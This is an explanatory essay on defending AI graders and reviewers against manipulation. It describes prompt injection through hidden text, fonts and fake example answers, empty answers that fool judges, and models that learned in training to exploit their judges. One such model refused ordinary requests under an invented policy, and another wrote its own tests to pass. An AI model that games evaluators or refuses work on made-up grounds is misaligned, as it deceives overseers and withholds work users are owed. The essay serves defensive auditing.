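In summer 2012 many schools complained that their GCSE English grades were lower than they had predicted. Ofqual's *GCSE English 2012* (2012) reports the inquiry that followed. Teachers had marked 60% of the qualification, as coursework done under supervision. The results counted in the main measure of each school's performance. Students could take parts of the course at different times, and the awarding bodies had published the January grade boundaries, which many schools assumed would hardly change in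 June. If a student had already sat the written paper, her teacher could use those boundaries to work out how many coursework marks she needed for a C.

The January boundary for one AQA coursework unit was 43 marks. At five schools that AQA chose as examples, 69 of the 767 students got exactly 43 in June and nobody got 42. These schools don't show how common the practice was, but Ofqual found similar spikes just above the expected boundaries in total marks for the qualification, among students who had sat the written paper early. Teachers behaved in much the same way when less was at stake. In that year's national phonics check for Year 1 pupils, teachers knew the pass mark was 32. Fewer than 10,000 children scored 31, and more than 40,000 scored 32.

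Bunching alone doesn't prove that teachers inflated marks, because they could have coached students until the work deserved a 43. But average marks for similar pieces of work were higher in June than in January, and moderators tended to give lower marks than the schools had.

Moderation let most of this through. The tolerance was 6% of the maximum mark, and AQA found 95.2% of schools within it in English language and 92.4% in English. When AQA analysed about a fifth of these schools, their marks clearly tended to be generous. Errors unrelated to anyone's interests would have left about as many schools too severe as too generous. Each school passed its own check, and the pattern was visible only across many schools. Moderators also checked one unit at a time, while teachers were aiming at a total for the whole qualification.

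Suppose coursework is marked out of 100, each grade spans 10 marks, and students are evenly spread. A teacher who adds 6 marks to everyone stays within the moderation tolerance and lifts 60% of the class by a grade. Another teacher adds marks only to students within 6 marks of the next grade, and only as many as each needs. This lifts the same 60% but raises the class average by just 2.1 marks, so it is harder to detect.

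Senior examiners compensated by raising the grade boundaries in June. This kept national results steady but penalised students whose teachers had marked accurately. Public Sector Executive reported that a teachers' union wanted the exams regraded. David Blow, a data expert for a head teachers' association, argued in TES's *GCSE English 2012 grading scandal* that the new standard was too harsh and had kept almost 18,000 students from getting a C or above. He may be right about the overall standard, but a harsh standard wouldn't explain why nobody at the five schools scored 42.

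None of the schools interviewed for the inquiry thought it had done anything improper, although many suspected their neighbours. Teachers who know the tolerance can start aiming for it without planning a fraud. Ofqual had the awarding bodies tighten moderation and hold back the following January's grades until June, so that teachers would no longer know what to aim for.

### What changes when someone wants to fool the marker

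Honest marking errors fall on students regardless of what the students want, but an adversary causes errors for their own benefit. Suppose 10,000 people compete for 100 prizes, and 50 of them use a trick that always wins. The evaluator is wrong about only 0.5% of submissions, which would be an excellent error rate in ordinary marking, yet half the prizes go to the wrong people. A random sample of 300 submissions would have a 22% chance of missing all 50 cheats.

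Exams also benefit from having many examiners, who make partly independent errors. A trick that impresses one examiner may not impress another, so a student whose paper is split among ten examiners can't rely on it. When one AI model marks everything, a trick that works once will probably work for everyone who learns it. Switching to another model may not help. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write attacks against one AI reviewer of research papers, and the attacks also worked on Gemini models and GPT-5.4.

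A student who wanted to find out what human examiners over-reward would have to sit the exam and wait about two months for each result. Someone with access to the evaluator's AI model, or a similar one, can try many versions of an essay in an afternoon and submit the one that scores best. A weakness that affects 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers can then appear in every answer written to exploit it, so finding no errors in a sample of ordinary answers gives little assurance that the evaluator can withstand deliberate attacks.

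Honest faults usually stay where they are until someone repairs them. The IELTS faults affected the same four question types for two years and didn't move elsewhere when Cambridge English began looking for them. An adversary whose trick stops working can look for another. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI judges, describes an automated search of 1.5 million sentences that found new phrases that fooled the judges. A list of banned phrases would therefore always be incomplete. Likewise, a successful check covers only the attacks in use when someone drew the sample.

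Finally, a moderator reads the same pages as the teacher, but an AI evaluator often reads text that software has extracted from a file. That text may include white letters on a white background, or characters that a special font displays as different ones. Hidden text can't influence a checker who reads only the visible page and marks blind, so her mark will differ from the AI's, but she won't see why. If she follows the outlier rule for coursework, she may correct that one mark and miss everyone else who used the same trick. If she sees the AI's reasons before she marks, the hidden text can influence her through those reasons.

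### From nonsense essays to hidden instructions

People were fooling automated markers long before language models. Older scoring engines measured features such as length and vocabulary, which a writer can supply without making an argument. In 2001 ETS published a test in which writing experts tried to trick its engine, and one got the top score by repeating a few paragraphs dozens of times. In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing scholar at MIT, and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into nonsense essays, and commercial engines gave the essays high marks. Fixed rules like those in Texas, which give largely copied essays a zero, stop only the crudest of these tricks.

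Language models are better at recognising nonsense, but they are also built to follow instructions, and they don't always distinguish the organisation's instructions from text in a student's answer. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that adding a hidden instruction to national exam essays marked out of 27 raised the marks by 6.43 on average, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. The evaluator's own instructions included no protection, so these figures are close to a worst case.

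Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested five AI graders on 30 questions, with 100 real student answers per question. They assumed a student who doesn't know the questions in advance and must add the same text to every answer. Across three kinds of attack, the added text raised the mark 56.9% of the time. This figure counts any rise, however small, so some of the rises may be ordinary variation between runs.

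Direct instructions to give full marks succeeded every time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but less than 10% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A less obvious attack worked better on Claude. It placed 32 other student answers before the student's own, each with full marks and approving comments regardless of quality, so that the grader would treat them as examples of the standard. This raised Claude's marks for 20% to 72% of answers, depending on the question set.

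Li and colleagues then tried two defences: a warning in the grader's instructions, and a guard model, which is a separate AI system that screens answers before the grader sees them. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Grader | Direct instruction, with warning | Direct instruction, with guard | Falsely marked examples, with warning | Falsely marked examples, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
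| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The warning changed honest students' marks by less than 1%, so it does them little harm, but it is a weak defence by itself. The guard did much better, although the comparison assumes that someone restores the correct mark to every answer it catches. The guard missed about a fifth of the submissions with falsely marked examples. A person would notice 32 extra answers immediately if they were visible, so this attack works better on software than on a human reader.

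A guard also flags some honest students. The published results imply that it caught about 94% of direct instructions and flagged about 0.4% of ordinary answers. If 100 of 100,000 students tried this attack, the guard would catch about 94 of them and flag about 380 honest ones, so someone has to read the flagged answers before accusing anyone.

### AI reviewers of research papers

Some researchers have already tried hidden instructions on AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv contained them in July 2025. One defence is that the instructions expose reviewers who secretly use AI. The paper rejects this because the instructions consistently served the manuscript authors' own interests. A trap could ask for an odd phrase in the review instead of praise.

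*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and still found only limited evidence that this has changed conference decisions. The AAAI conference produced AI reviews of all 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. The AI gave no scores or recommendations, so an author who fooled it would have gained less than one who fooled an AI that could accept papers.

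In experiments, hidden instructions can greatly increase the ratings AI reviewers give to papers. Xin and colleagues added such instructions to 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Five AI reviewers raised their ratings by an average of 1.61 points out of 10, ranging from 0.31 for a specialised reviewing model to 4.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers. They used a font that made an instruction look like an ordinary line of text to people, while software still read the instruction. This raised a substantial share of weak papers to ratings high enough for acceptance, though the effect again depended heavily on the model.

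An author may be able to raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding prompts in the paper. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrote the framing of research papers but left the data, figures, equations and results unchanged. It read an AI reviewer's comments, revised the paper, asked for new reviews and kept the new version only if the reviews improved. After at most eight rounds, scores had risen by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers had gained at least one point. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

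Clearer writing can deserve a slightly better score, and part of the gain may have come from keeping the version with the luckiest reviews. But some of the most effective changes reframed how the paper related to earlier work or expanded its discussion, while polishing individual passages helped much less. AI reviewers sometimes treated a limitation as less serious because the paper discussed it, even though the authors hadn't fixed it. AI reviewers can also overlook damage to a paper. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers made 391 edits that broke a critical link between a paper's evidence and its claims, and the AI reviewers' scores changed no more than they did after harmless edits.

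Presentation is harder to police than hidden text because it breaks no rule and the human checker reads it too. If the new framing also persuades her, her mark will agree with the AI's. If it doesn't, a gap of about one point out of ten will look like ordinary disagreement between reviewers, much as a few extra coursework marks did in 2012.

### Answers with almost nothing in them

Some AI judges accept answers with no content, even when they have a known solution to compare them with. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only answers up to 35% of the time. Some judges also accepted phrases that usually introduce a solution, with no solution after them.

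An AI judge can seem robust on a dozen tests and still fail badly on another. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven judges with 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer to 471 maths problems. xVerify, a judge trained specifically to check answers, accepted no kind on more than 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6 35B, a much larger general model from 2026, rejected nearly everything but accepted one punctuation mark as correct on 84.7% of problems. They also tested a related model, Qwen3.8 27B, which accepted no kind on more than 1.5%.

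### When training finds the weakness

When an AI model learns from a judge's scores, training strengthens any odd habit that happens to earn high marks, so an attack can arise without anyone intending it. Training also tests the judge many more times than any student could. Even the short training runs in Lyu and colleagues' study included 76,800 scored answers each.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate them on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained other models to get high scores from these judges.

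Some judges gave a score immediately. Models trained on them eventually got almost 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the large model fell, a familiar sign that a model has learned to exploit its judge. Other judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. For models trained on these judges, scores from both the small judge and the large model kept rising, so the training seemed to have worked.

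The researchers then read more than 100 answers from a model built on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Throughout these answers, it cited an invented policy that banned whatever the user had asked for, added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, and then praised its own refusal.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the creative writing section of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. It won only 39% of comparisons on the benchmark's harder problems, but a version trained on comparisons instead of scores won 86%. The researchers had put rules against such tricks in the large model's instructions from the start, and adding rules about this strategy didn't stop it. Two other models trained in the same way did much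 worse on the benchmark, so the outcome isn't inevitable.

Testing the judges on ordinary answers gave little warning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, the biggest of the quick judges scored 87.8 and the judge behind the refusing model scored 85.9. The large model could not catch the problem either, because it had the same weakness, just as evaluator E shared its examiner's mistakes in the earlier example. A person who read even one answer would have seen the problem, since the model used the trick everywhere. But training can also produce subtler habits, such as slightly overlong answers, which nobody would recognise from a single answer.

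Lyu and colleagues asked which of a judge's weaknesses a model will learn to exploit first during training. They estimated this by multiplying how often the model already produces a kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose each training step has 256 answers. If 1% are of a kind that the judge accepts 90% of the time, about 2.3 earn a reward. If 4% are of a kind that it accepts 60% of the time, about 6.1 do. The model should learn to produce the second kind first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

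In their main experiment, the model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of 36 training runs. The kind of answer with the highest product came first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. An audit of the judge alone therefore can't show what will go wrong, and a judge that is safe with one model may not be safe with another.

Exploitation occurred only when the researchers had planted bad answers in the model's earlier training, and only on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom earned a reward. They had to plant the answers because the original model had produced only 19 of them in 174,760 attempts. But the study used one small model and short runs, and a larger model may find weaknesses that nobody has listed. When the researchers blocked the kind of answer that had won, exploitation moved to another kind and started only 10 or 20 steps later.

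### Defences that have worked

Training a judge for a narrow job has had the clearest success. None of the models trained against xVerify learned to exploit it, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes specially trained judges that accepted almost none of the empty answers. These judges check answers against a known solution, however, so their record is weak evidence of how well a trained judge would handle essays or research papers.

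The evidence on whether newer general models are safer is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted direct instructions well as a grader, but *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) reports that attacks on its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 80% of the time when it reviewed papers. That study found that larger models were often easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better, including disguised ones. It also found that small changes to a paper's figures alone could mislead AI reviewers, and a filter that reads only text would miss these changes. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so they don't show whether the newer Claude model is more resistant.

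Giving attackers less information may also help. In the grading study by Li, Filippov and colleagues, a system that refined its attacks using only the marks did worse than instructions written by people, apparently because a mark doesn't show why an attempt failed. Yang and colleagues' system, which could read full reviews, did much better, though it attacked different evaluators in a different way. Withholding the reasons would also make it harder for honest students to learn from their marks or appeal them.

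Xin and colleagues tried to train an AI reviewer to keep up with changing attacks. They trained one model to write hidden instructions that raised the scores the reviewer gave, then trained the reviewer to give each attacked paper the same review it had given the clean version. They then retrained the attacking model against the improved reviewer and repeated the cycle. After several rounds, the reviewer ranked attacked papers more accurately than one trained on a fixed set of attacks. This approach needs a clean version of each paper and a correct review of it for the reviewer to copy. It is better suited to hidden instructions, which should never raise a score, than to changes in presentation, where the reviewer has to decide how much of the improvement is real.

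## Designing spot-checks for an AI evaluator under attack

None of these defences stops every attack, so people still have to check some of an AI evaluator's decisions. Most of the routine for catching honest errors still applies, including blind first marks and planted test answers. But an organisation that expects attacks has to change how it selects decisions to check, show its checkers more information, and respond differently when they find a problem.

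### Who gains from a wrong judgement

The organisation should first spend perhaps an afternoon writing down who would gain from a wrong judgement, which decisions would benefit them, and what they would lose if caught.

| Who gains | Which decisions | What being caught costs |
|---|---|---|
| A student | Marks just above a grade boundary | The result, and perhaps the right to sit other exams |
| A school | Many marks, each slightly too high | Its reputation and future entries |
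| An anonymous author | Acceptance of one paper | That paper |
| An AI model in training | Any answer that earns a high score | Nothing, unless training lowers the score |

The list should also include anyone who gains when somebody else's mark is too low, such as a rival for the same prize.

In the earlier contest for 100 prizes, 300 random checks had a 22% chance of missing all 50 cheats. Checking only the 100 winners takes a third of the effort and ensures that a checker sees every successful cheat. Few cases are this easy. In an exam, for example, thousands of marks may lie just above a grade boundary. Even so, it still helps to concentrate checks where cheating gains the most. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) says that arms control inspectors have to put more effort into the areas where breaking the rules is more profitable.

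### Targeted checks and a random floor

Suppose an AI evaluator has made 100,000 decisions, attackers have fooled it in 100 of them, and human checkers can review 1,000. If the checkers choose all 1,000 at random and recognise every attack they see, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one attack.

Risk signals can improve on this. A signal might be a mark far above the student's other results, or text in the file that isn't visible on the page. Suppose such signals flag 5,000 decisions, including 60 of the 100 attacks. If checkers draw 500 of these, they have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one attack, and they find six on average.

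But attackers may learn what triggers the flag and avoid it. The pool then contains no attacks, and only the other 500 checks, drawn at random from all 100,000 decisions, can find one. They have a 39% chance of doing so. These 500 checks are the random floor, the share of human checks that is always drawn at random, regardless of risk signals.

| Targeted checks | Random checks | Chance of finding an attack | Chance if attackers avoid the flag |
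|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 250 | 750 | 98% | 53% |
| 500 | 500 | Over 99% | 39% |
| 750 | 250 | Over 99% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0 | Over 99% | 0% |

The first 250 targeted checks are very valuable, but replacing the last 500 random checks with targeted ones adds less than one percentage point to the chance of finding an attack and loses the 39% chance that the random checks provide. If checkers catch only 60% of the attacks they see, the 500 targeted checks still have a 97% chance of finding one, but the chance for the 500 random checks falls to 26%.

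The minimum set of random checks takes about 83 hours at ten minutes a check. If attackers avoid being flagged, these checks find nothing in three rounds out of five. Managers who cut them would also lose the sample for estimating the evaluator's overall accuracy.

Airport security had a similar debate. *Carnival Booth* argues that an American system that used profiles to choose passengers for extra searches was less secure than searching at random, because a terrorist group could find out which of its members the system didn't select. ASIS International's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (2009) reports a mathematical analysis by the computer scientist William Press, in which strong profiling found no more offenders than random screening. Both are arguments against relying on profiles alone, but they don't rule out combining profiles with random checks. In the example above,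 that mixture does better than random checks alone as long as some attackers haven't learned to avoid the flag.

### A second AI as the first filter

A second AI could judge all 100,000 submissions and send people the cases where the two disagree. This takes no human time, but it can't flag an error that both models make, and AI models share many of their errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to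 0.3.

A panel of judges that share errors is worth fewer independent votes than it has members. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. An organisation that skipped human checks whenever its models agreed would have missed about one error in every eleven such cases.

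Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

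This seems to favour a small and deliberately different model as the filter, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so they disagree with the first judge mostly when that judge is right. Suppose the first judge makes 8,000 errors in 100,000 decisions. With these accuracies and correlations, the two kinds of filter would perform roughly as follows.

| Second judge | Errors flagged | Correct decisions flagged | Share of flags that are errors |
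|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 3,200 | 3,200 | 50% |
| A small open model | 4,400 | 30,400 | 13% |

The small model flags more errors, but a person would have to read about eight of its flags to find one real error. Since 8% of all decisions are wrong, that is only slightly better than checking at random. The leading model is the more useful filter, but it repeats about 4,800 of the 8,000 errors, and only random checks can find those.

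These figures come from ordinary answers, and attacks can also transfer between models. A specialised detector isn't necessarily better. Xin and colleagues tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small off-the-shelf detector, on papers altered by their strongest attacker. It missed 88.1% of the attacked papers and raised false alarms on 10.6% of papers, so it flagged attacks hardly more often than honest work. Under the budget above, 500 checks of items it flagged would have a 43% chance of finding an attack, against 39% for 500 random checks. By contrast, the guard model in the earlier grading experiments caught most direct instructions and seldom flagged honest answers. An organisation therefore has to test any filter on the attacks it expects before relying on it.

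### Drawing the sample late and keeping the rule secret

As in moderation, the evaluator's decisions should be final before anyone draws the sample. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes a similar rule for one type of election audit, in which the voting system must commit to its reading of every ballot before auditors compare those readings with the paper ballots. With an AI evaluator, submissions must also close before the draw, so that nobody can tailor one to the sample. This delays the results. If submissions arrive all year, the organisation can close them in weekly batches.

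In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports on its own AI system in 12 rounds, 4 of which an auditor checks. If the company knew the schedule, it reported honestly in those four rounds and exaggerated in the other eight, so the auditor saw no discrepancy. A rule to audit every later round after one suspicious result didn't help, because the audits never produced one. Keeping the random draw of audit rounds private removed the company's protection. If the company exaggerates in eight rounds without knowing the schedule, the chance that all four audits fall on its honest rounds is 1 in 495.

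The organisation can announce that it checks some submissions at random, and even how many, but it should keep its risk signals secret. They will leak to some extent anyway. Avenhaus notes that regular fare dodgers in Munich often recognised ticket inspectors before the inspectors reached them. Similarly, people who compare notes on whose work was questioned can work out part of the selection rule, so the organisation should change the signals from time to time. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a rule that unfairly singles out one group, so someone independent should see the rule and the results for each group.

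### When the threat of a check is enough

Checks can also discourage attacks. Researchers study this with inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control research in the 1960s and describes later uses in accounting and environmental surveillance.

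Suppose a cheat gains *G* if nobody notices and otherwise loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. If the chance of being caught is *D*, cheating brings an average return of

(1 − *D*) × *G* − *D* × *P*

Honesty gains nothing, so cheating is worse than honesty on average when the chance of detection, *D*, is greater than *G* / (*G* + *P*), where *G* is the gain from undetected cheating and *P* is the penalty for detected cheating. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the threshold is 10%. People therefore have to check more than 10% of submissions if they catch every cheat in the ones they check, or more than about 17% if they catch only 60%. Raising the gain to 3 with the same penalty raises the detection threshold to 25%.

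The formula depends on whether a caught cheat keeps the gain. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, assume the cheat does, which makes the threshold *G* / *P*, or 11% here. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) make the same assumption in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* and give the example of China, which fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. In this model, the fine deters a company with nothing to earn from honest trade if the chance of being caught exceeds 10% to 20%, depending on the fine.

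An organisation that checks only 1% of submissions at random would need a penalty more than 99 times the gain to deter cheating. It can seldom impose a penalty that large for a few extra marks, but it might for a forged professional qualification. It can also make detection more likely by keeping submissions and searching them again later. If submitters believe that a later search has a 10% chance of exposing them, a penalty just over 9 times the gain is enough.

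The organisation also has to commit itself to the checks. In the standard model, where both sides keep adjusting to each other, cheating settles at the rate where the expected benefit of a check equals its cost, however large the penalty. If a check costs 1 and catching a cheat is worth 20, that rate is 5%. When cheating is rarer, the inspector saves money by checking less, and cheating returns. In von Stengel's (2014) *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector avoids this by committing to a random schedule in advance, and the other side then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. An organisation should therefore keep its minimum rate of random checks even after a year when it finds little cheating, and shouldn't let submitters see when it has used up its checks.

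Without a penalty, *P* is zero and the threshold is 100%, so cheating is worthwhile unless the organisation catches everyone. If caught, an anonymous author who loses only the paper can submit it again under another name. If each attempt has a 10% chance of detection, the author needs an average of 1.1 attempts to get through. Verified identities, deposits and bans create a penalty, but they also put off honest people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

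A deployed AI model has no money or career to lose either, but random checks may still restrain it. In simulations described in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), AI agents that expected random checks of a few claims seldom got bad proposals approved, even when the private benefit of cheating outweighed the expected penalty. But deterrence can't fully explain why the agents held back when cheating was worthwhile, so this is weak evidence about models that training has pushed towards cheating.

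During training, developers can penalize cheating by lowering an answer's score when a check exposes it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that checking only some answers can reduce cheating, provided that the correction outweighs the pressure to cheat. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested several ways to allocate such checks on a small language model that was already cheating in about a quarter of its answers to programming problems. The model could pass a quick test by writing the test itself, but a full set of tests would expose this.

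An accepted answer earned 3.5 points, an ordinary failure 0.5, and an exposed cheat −2.5. Compared with an honest failure, a cheat gained 3 points if it was accepted and lost 3 if it was exposed, so the formula gives a threshold of 50%. Random checks of a third of the accepted answers fell short of this, and cheating rose to between 46% and 56% of answers, much as it did without checks. Targeted checks, with the same penalty and about half as many checks overall, cut cheating almost to zero within about ten training steps. They covered the problems on which the fewest of the model's 16 attempts had passed, because training reinforces rare successes most strongly.

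The formula is only a rough guide to training. With a much larger penalty, the threshold was 20%, yet cheating persisted or returned in three of four runs where the researchers checked 40% of accepted answers. This is partly because the training method rescales scores within each group of attempts, which can weaken the effect of a large penalty.

The penalty also affected where the model cheated. When an exposed cheat earned the same 0.5 as an ordinary failure, targeted checks failed. Cheating spread to problems on which most attempts passed, which the checks didn't cover, though the model had no plan to avoid them. A minimum rate of random checks would have been too low to stop this cheating, but it could have shown the developers that the cheating had moved.

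### What the checker has to see

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that applicants can hide instructions in a grant application's formatting, in unusual characters or in blank space. It proposes converting every application to a standard form before the AI reads it, and recording any attempts to instruct the AI as part of the evaluation.

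Conversion makes attacks harder, but it may destroy the evidence, so the organisation has to keep the original file. A checker should first mark the page as a person would see it. She should then see the exact text that the evaluator received, with hidden characters made visible and any differences from the page highlighted. This order keeps her first mark independent of the hidden text and still lets her find out why the evaluator's mark differs from hers. If the second look takes two minutes, it adds about 33 hours to 1,000 checks.

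Software can compare the visible page with the extracted text for all 100,000 submissions and flag large differences. Some differences will have innocent causes, such as image descriptions for blind readers or leftover template text. The comparison also can't detect a fully visible attack, such as a paper reframed to suit an AI reviewer.

### Attack seeds

British airports use security equipment with an approved library of fictional threat images, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*. The images let an airport test whether its screeners would notice a weapon without using a real one. Attack seeds test an AI evaluator in the same way. They are submissions with known definitive marks, to which someone has added a known attack.

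Each seed should have a clean version and an attacked version. Any increase in the attacked version's mark beyond the evaluator's ordinary variation between runs shows the effect of the attack. If an attack doesn't noticeably raise the mark in any of 300 pairs, it probably succeeds on less than about 1% of similar submissions. This test takes only computer time, so an organisation can run it on every kind of attack it knows.

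The same attack seeds can test both the filter and the checkers. At ten minutes each, 30 seeds take each checker five hours. They require the same precautions as other planted errors.

Seeds gradually become less useful for testing an evaluator against new attacks. Attackers change their methods, and developers who train an evaluator on the seeds may teach it to recognise those examples and little else. Writing new seeds is therefore a continuing task, and it takes most of the effort in this step. Part of the set should always be hidden from the people who build the evaluator. Retired seeds are still worth running, because a later version may be vulnerable to an old trick.

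### Checking until the evidence is strong enough

A fixed budget of 1,000 checks may be more than an organisation needs in one round and too few in the next. Election auditors can instead set the number as they go. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has a high, predetermined chance of reaching a full count. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) contrasts this with audits of a fixed percentage of ballots, which generally don't control the risk of confirming the wrong winner.

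The number of ballots to check depends heavily on the margin. In one method from *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016), auditors who accept a 1% risk start by checking a number of ballots equal to about 10 divided by the margin. That is about 100 ballots for a lead of 10% of the ballots, and about 1,000 for a lead of 1%. For a very close contest in Tasmania, even accepting a 5% risk meant checking roughly 16,000 ballots, assuming they contained no errors.

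*RiLACS* (2021) treats such an audit as a sequential test, which auditors can stop at any point without weakening the guarantee. A simple version for an AI evaluator can provide evidence that fewer than 1% of its decisions are faulty. The checker starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.009) for each sound decision, and divides it by 10 for each faulty one. She stops when the score reaches 20. If 1% or more of the decisions are faulty, the chance that her score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often she checks it.

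| Faulty decisions found | Checks needed to reach a score of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 332 |
| 1 | 587 |
| 2 | 842 |

If the organisation can make only 1,000 checks and she hasn't reached 20 by then, it doesn't have the evidence it wanted. It should hold back the results or have people mark more of the work, instead of treating the end of the checks as a pass.

This method suits ordinary faults better than attacks. A fault rate below 1% would still allow the 50 cheats who took half the prizes. The organisation can apply the test separately to the most valuable decisions, but for an attack it also needs a stricter stopping rule.

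### One confirmed attack starts a search

Exam markers often make honest mistakes, so a checker may reasonably wait for several clear errors before investigating. But hidden instructions seldom get into a submission by accident, and other people may be using the same trick. After one confirmed attack, the checker should therefore stop the ordinary check and search for every submission that contains the same kind of attack.

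To confirm a suspected attack, a second person reads the original file, and the evaluator re-marks a copy several times with the suspect text removed. The mark should usually fall. If it doesn't change, the attempt failed, but searching other files for the same text is still worthwhile because it may have worked there.

Reviewers can infer little from one detected attack about how many others there are. If 500 random checks of 100,000 decisions reveal a single attack, the best estimate is 200 attacks in total, with a 95% range of about 5 to 1,100. When reviewers search for the others, they should look for the method as well as the wording. If the attack used hidden text, for example, searching for any text that is invisible on the page will also find attacks that are worded differently, which a search for the original phrase would miss.

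The search has to include old decisions. Burnat and Davidson's rule for suspicious results applies only to later rounds, so the results of earlier successful attacks would stand. An organisation should go back to the first round in which the attack could have worked. It can do this only if it has kept the original files and a record of the evaluator version, which takes up storage and reduces privacy to some extent. The search takes mostly computer time, but people have to read every match before anyone loses a mark or faces an accusation.

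The organisation should hold back unpublished results that the attack could have affected until the search is over. A reasonable rule is to end the search once people have reviewed all the matches and found no further example in a fresh random sample of 300 unmatched submissions, drawn from those with the most to gain. If that group has 2,000 submissions, probably no more than about 20 contain an attack that checkers would recognise. If the sample does contain an example, the search was too narrow, and someone has to widen it and draw a new sample. If the second sample also contains one, it is safer for people to mark the whole group.

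This rule doesn't work for persuasive presentation, because no single submission proves that anyone attacked the evaluator. The signs are a consistent gap between AI and human marks or a cluster of marks just above a boundary. An organisation has to treat these as systematic error and correct it without accusing individuals.

### When a model changes

A new version of the evaluator may resist one attack and be open to another. Before it marks any live work, it should mark all the attack seeds, including the retired ones, and people should check a fresh random sample of its ordinary decisions. Checks of the old version can't replace this. If a supplier changes models without notice, the organisation should ask for a fixed version or run a small set of seeds every day.

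An organisation that uses an AI evaluator to grade other models has to repeat its checks when those models change, even if the evaluator stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that AI judges tested on one model's answers became less accurate on another's, and that under attack many did little better than guessing whether an answer was harmful. The results depended on the combination of judge, attack and answering model.

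Running the seeds takes little effort, but 300 new human checks take 50 hours. If the evaluator or the models it grades change every month, the checks take 600 hours a year, which is a good reason to skip updates that bring no clear benefit.
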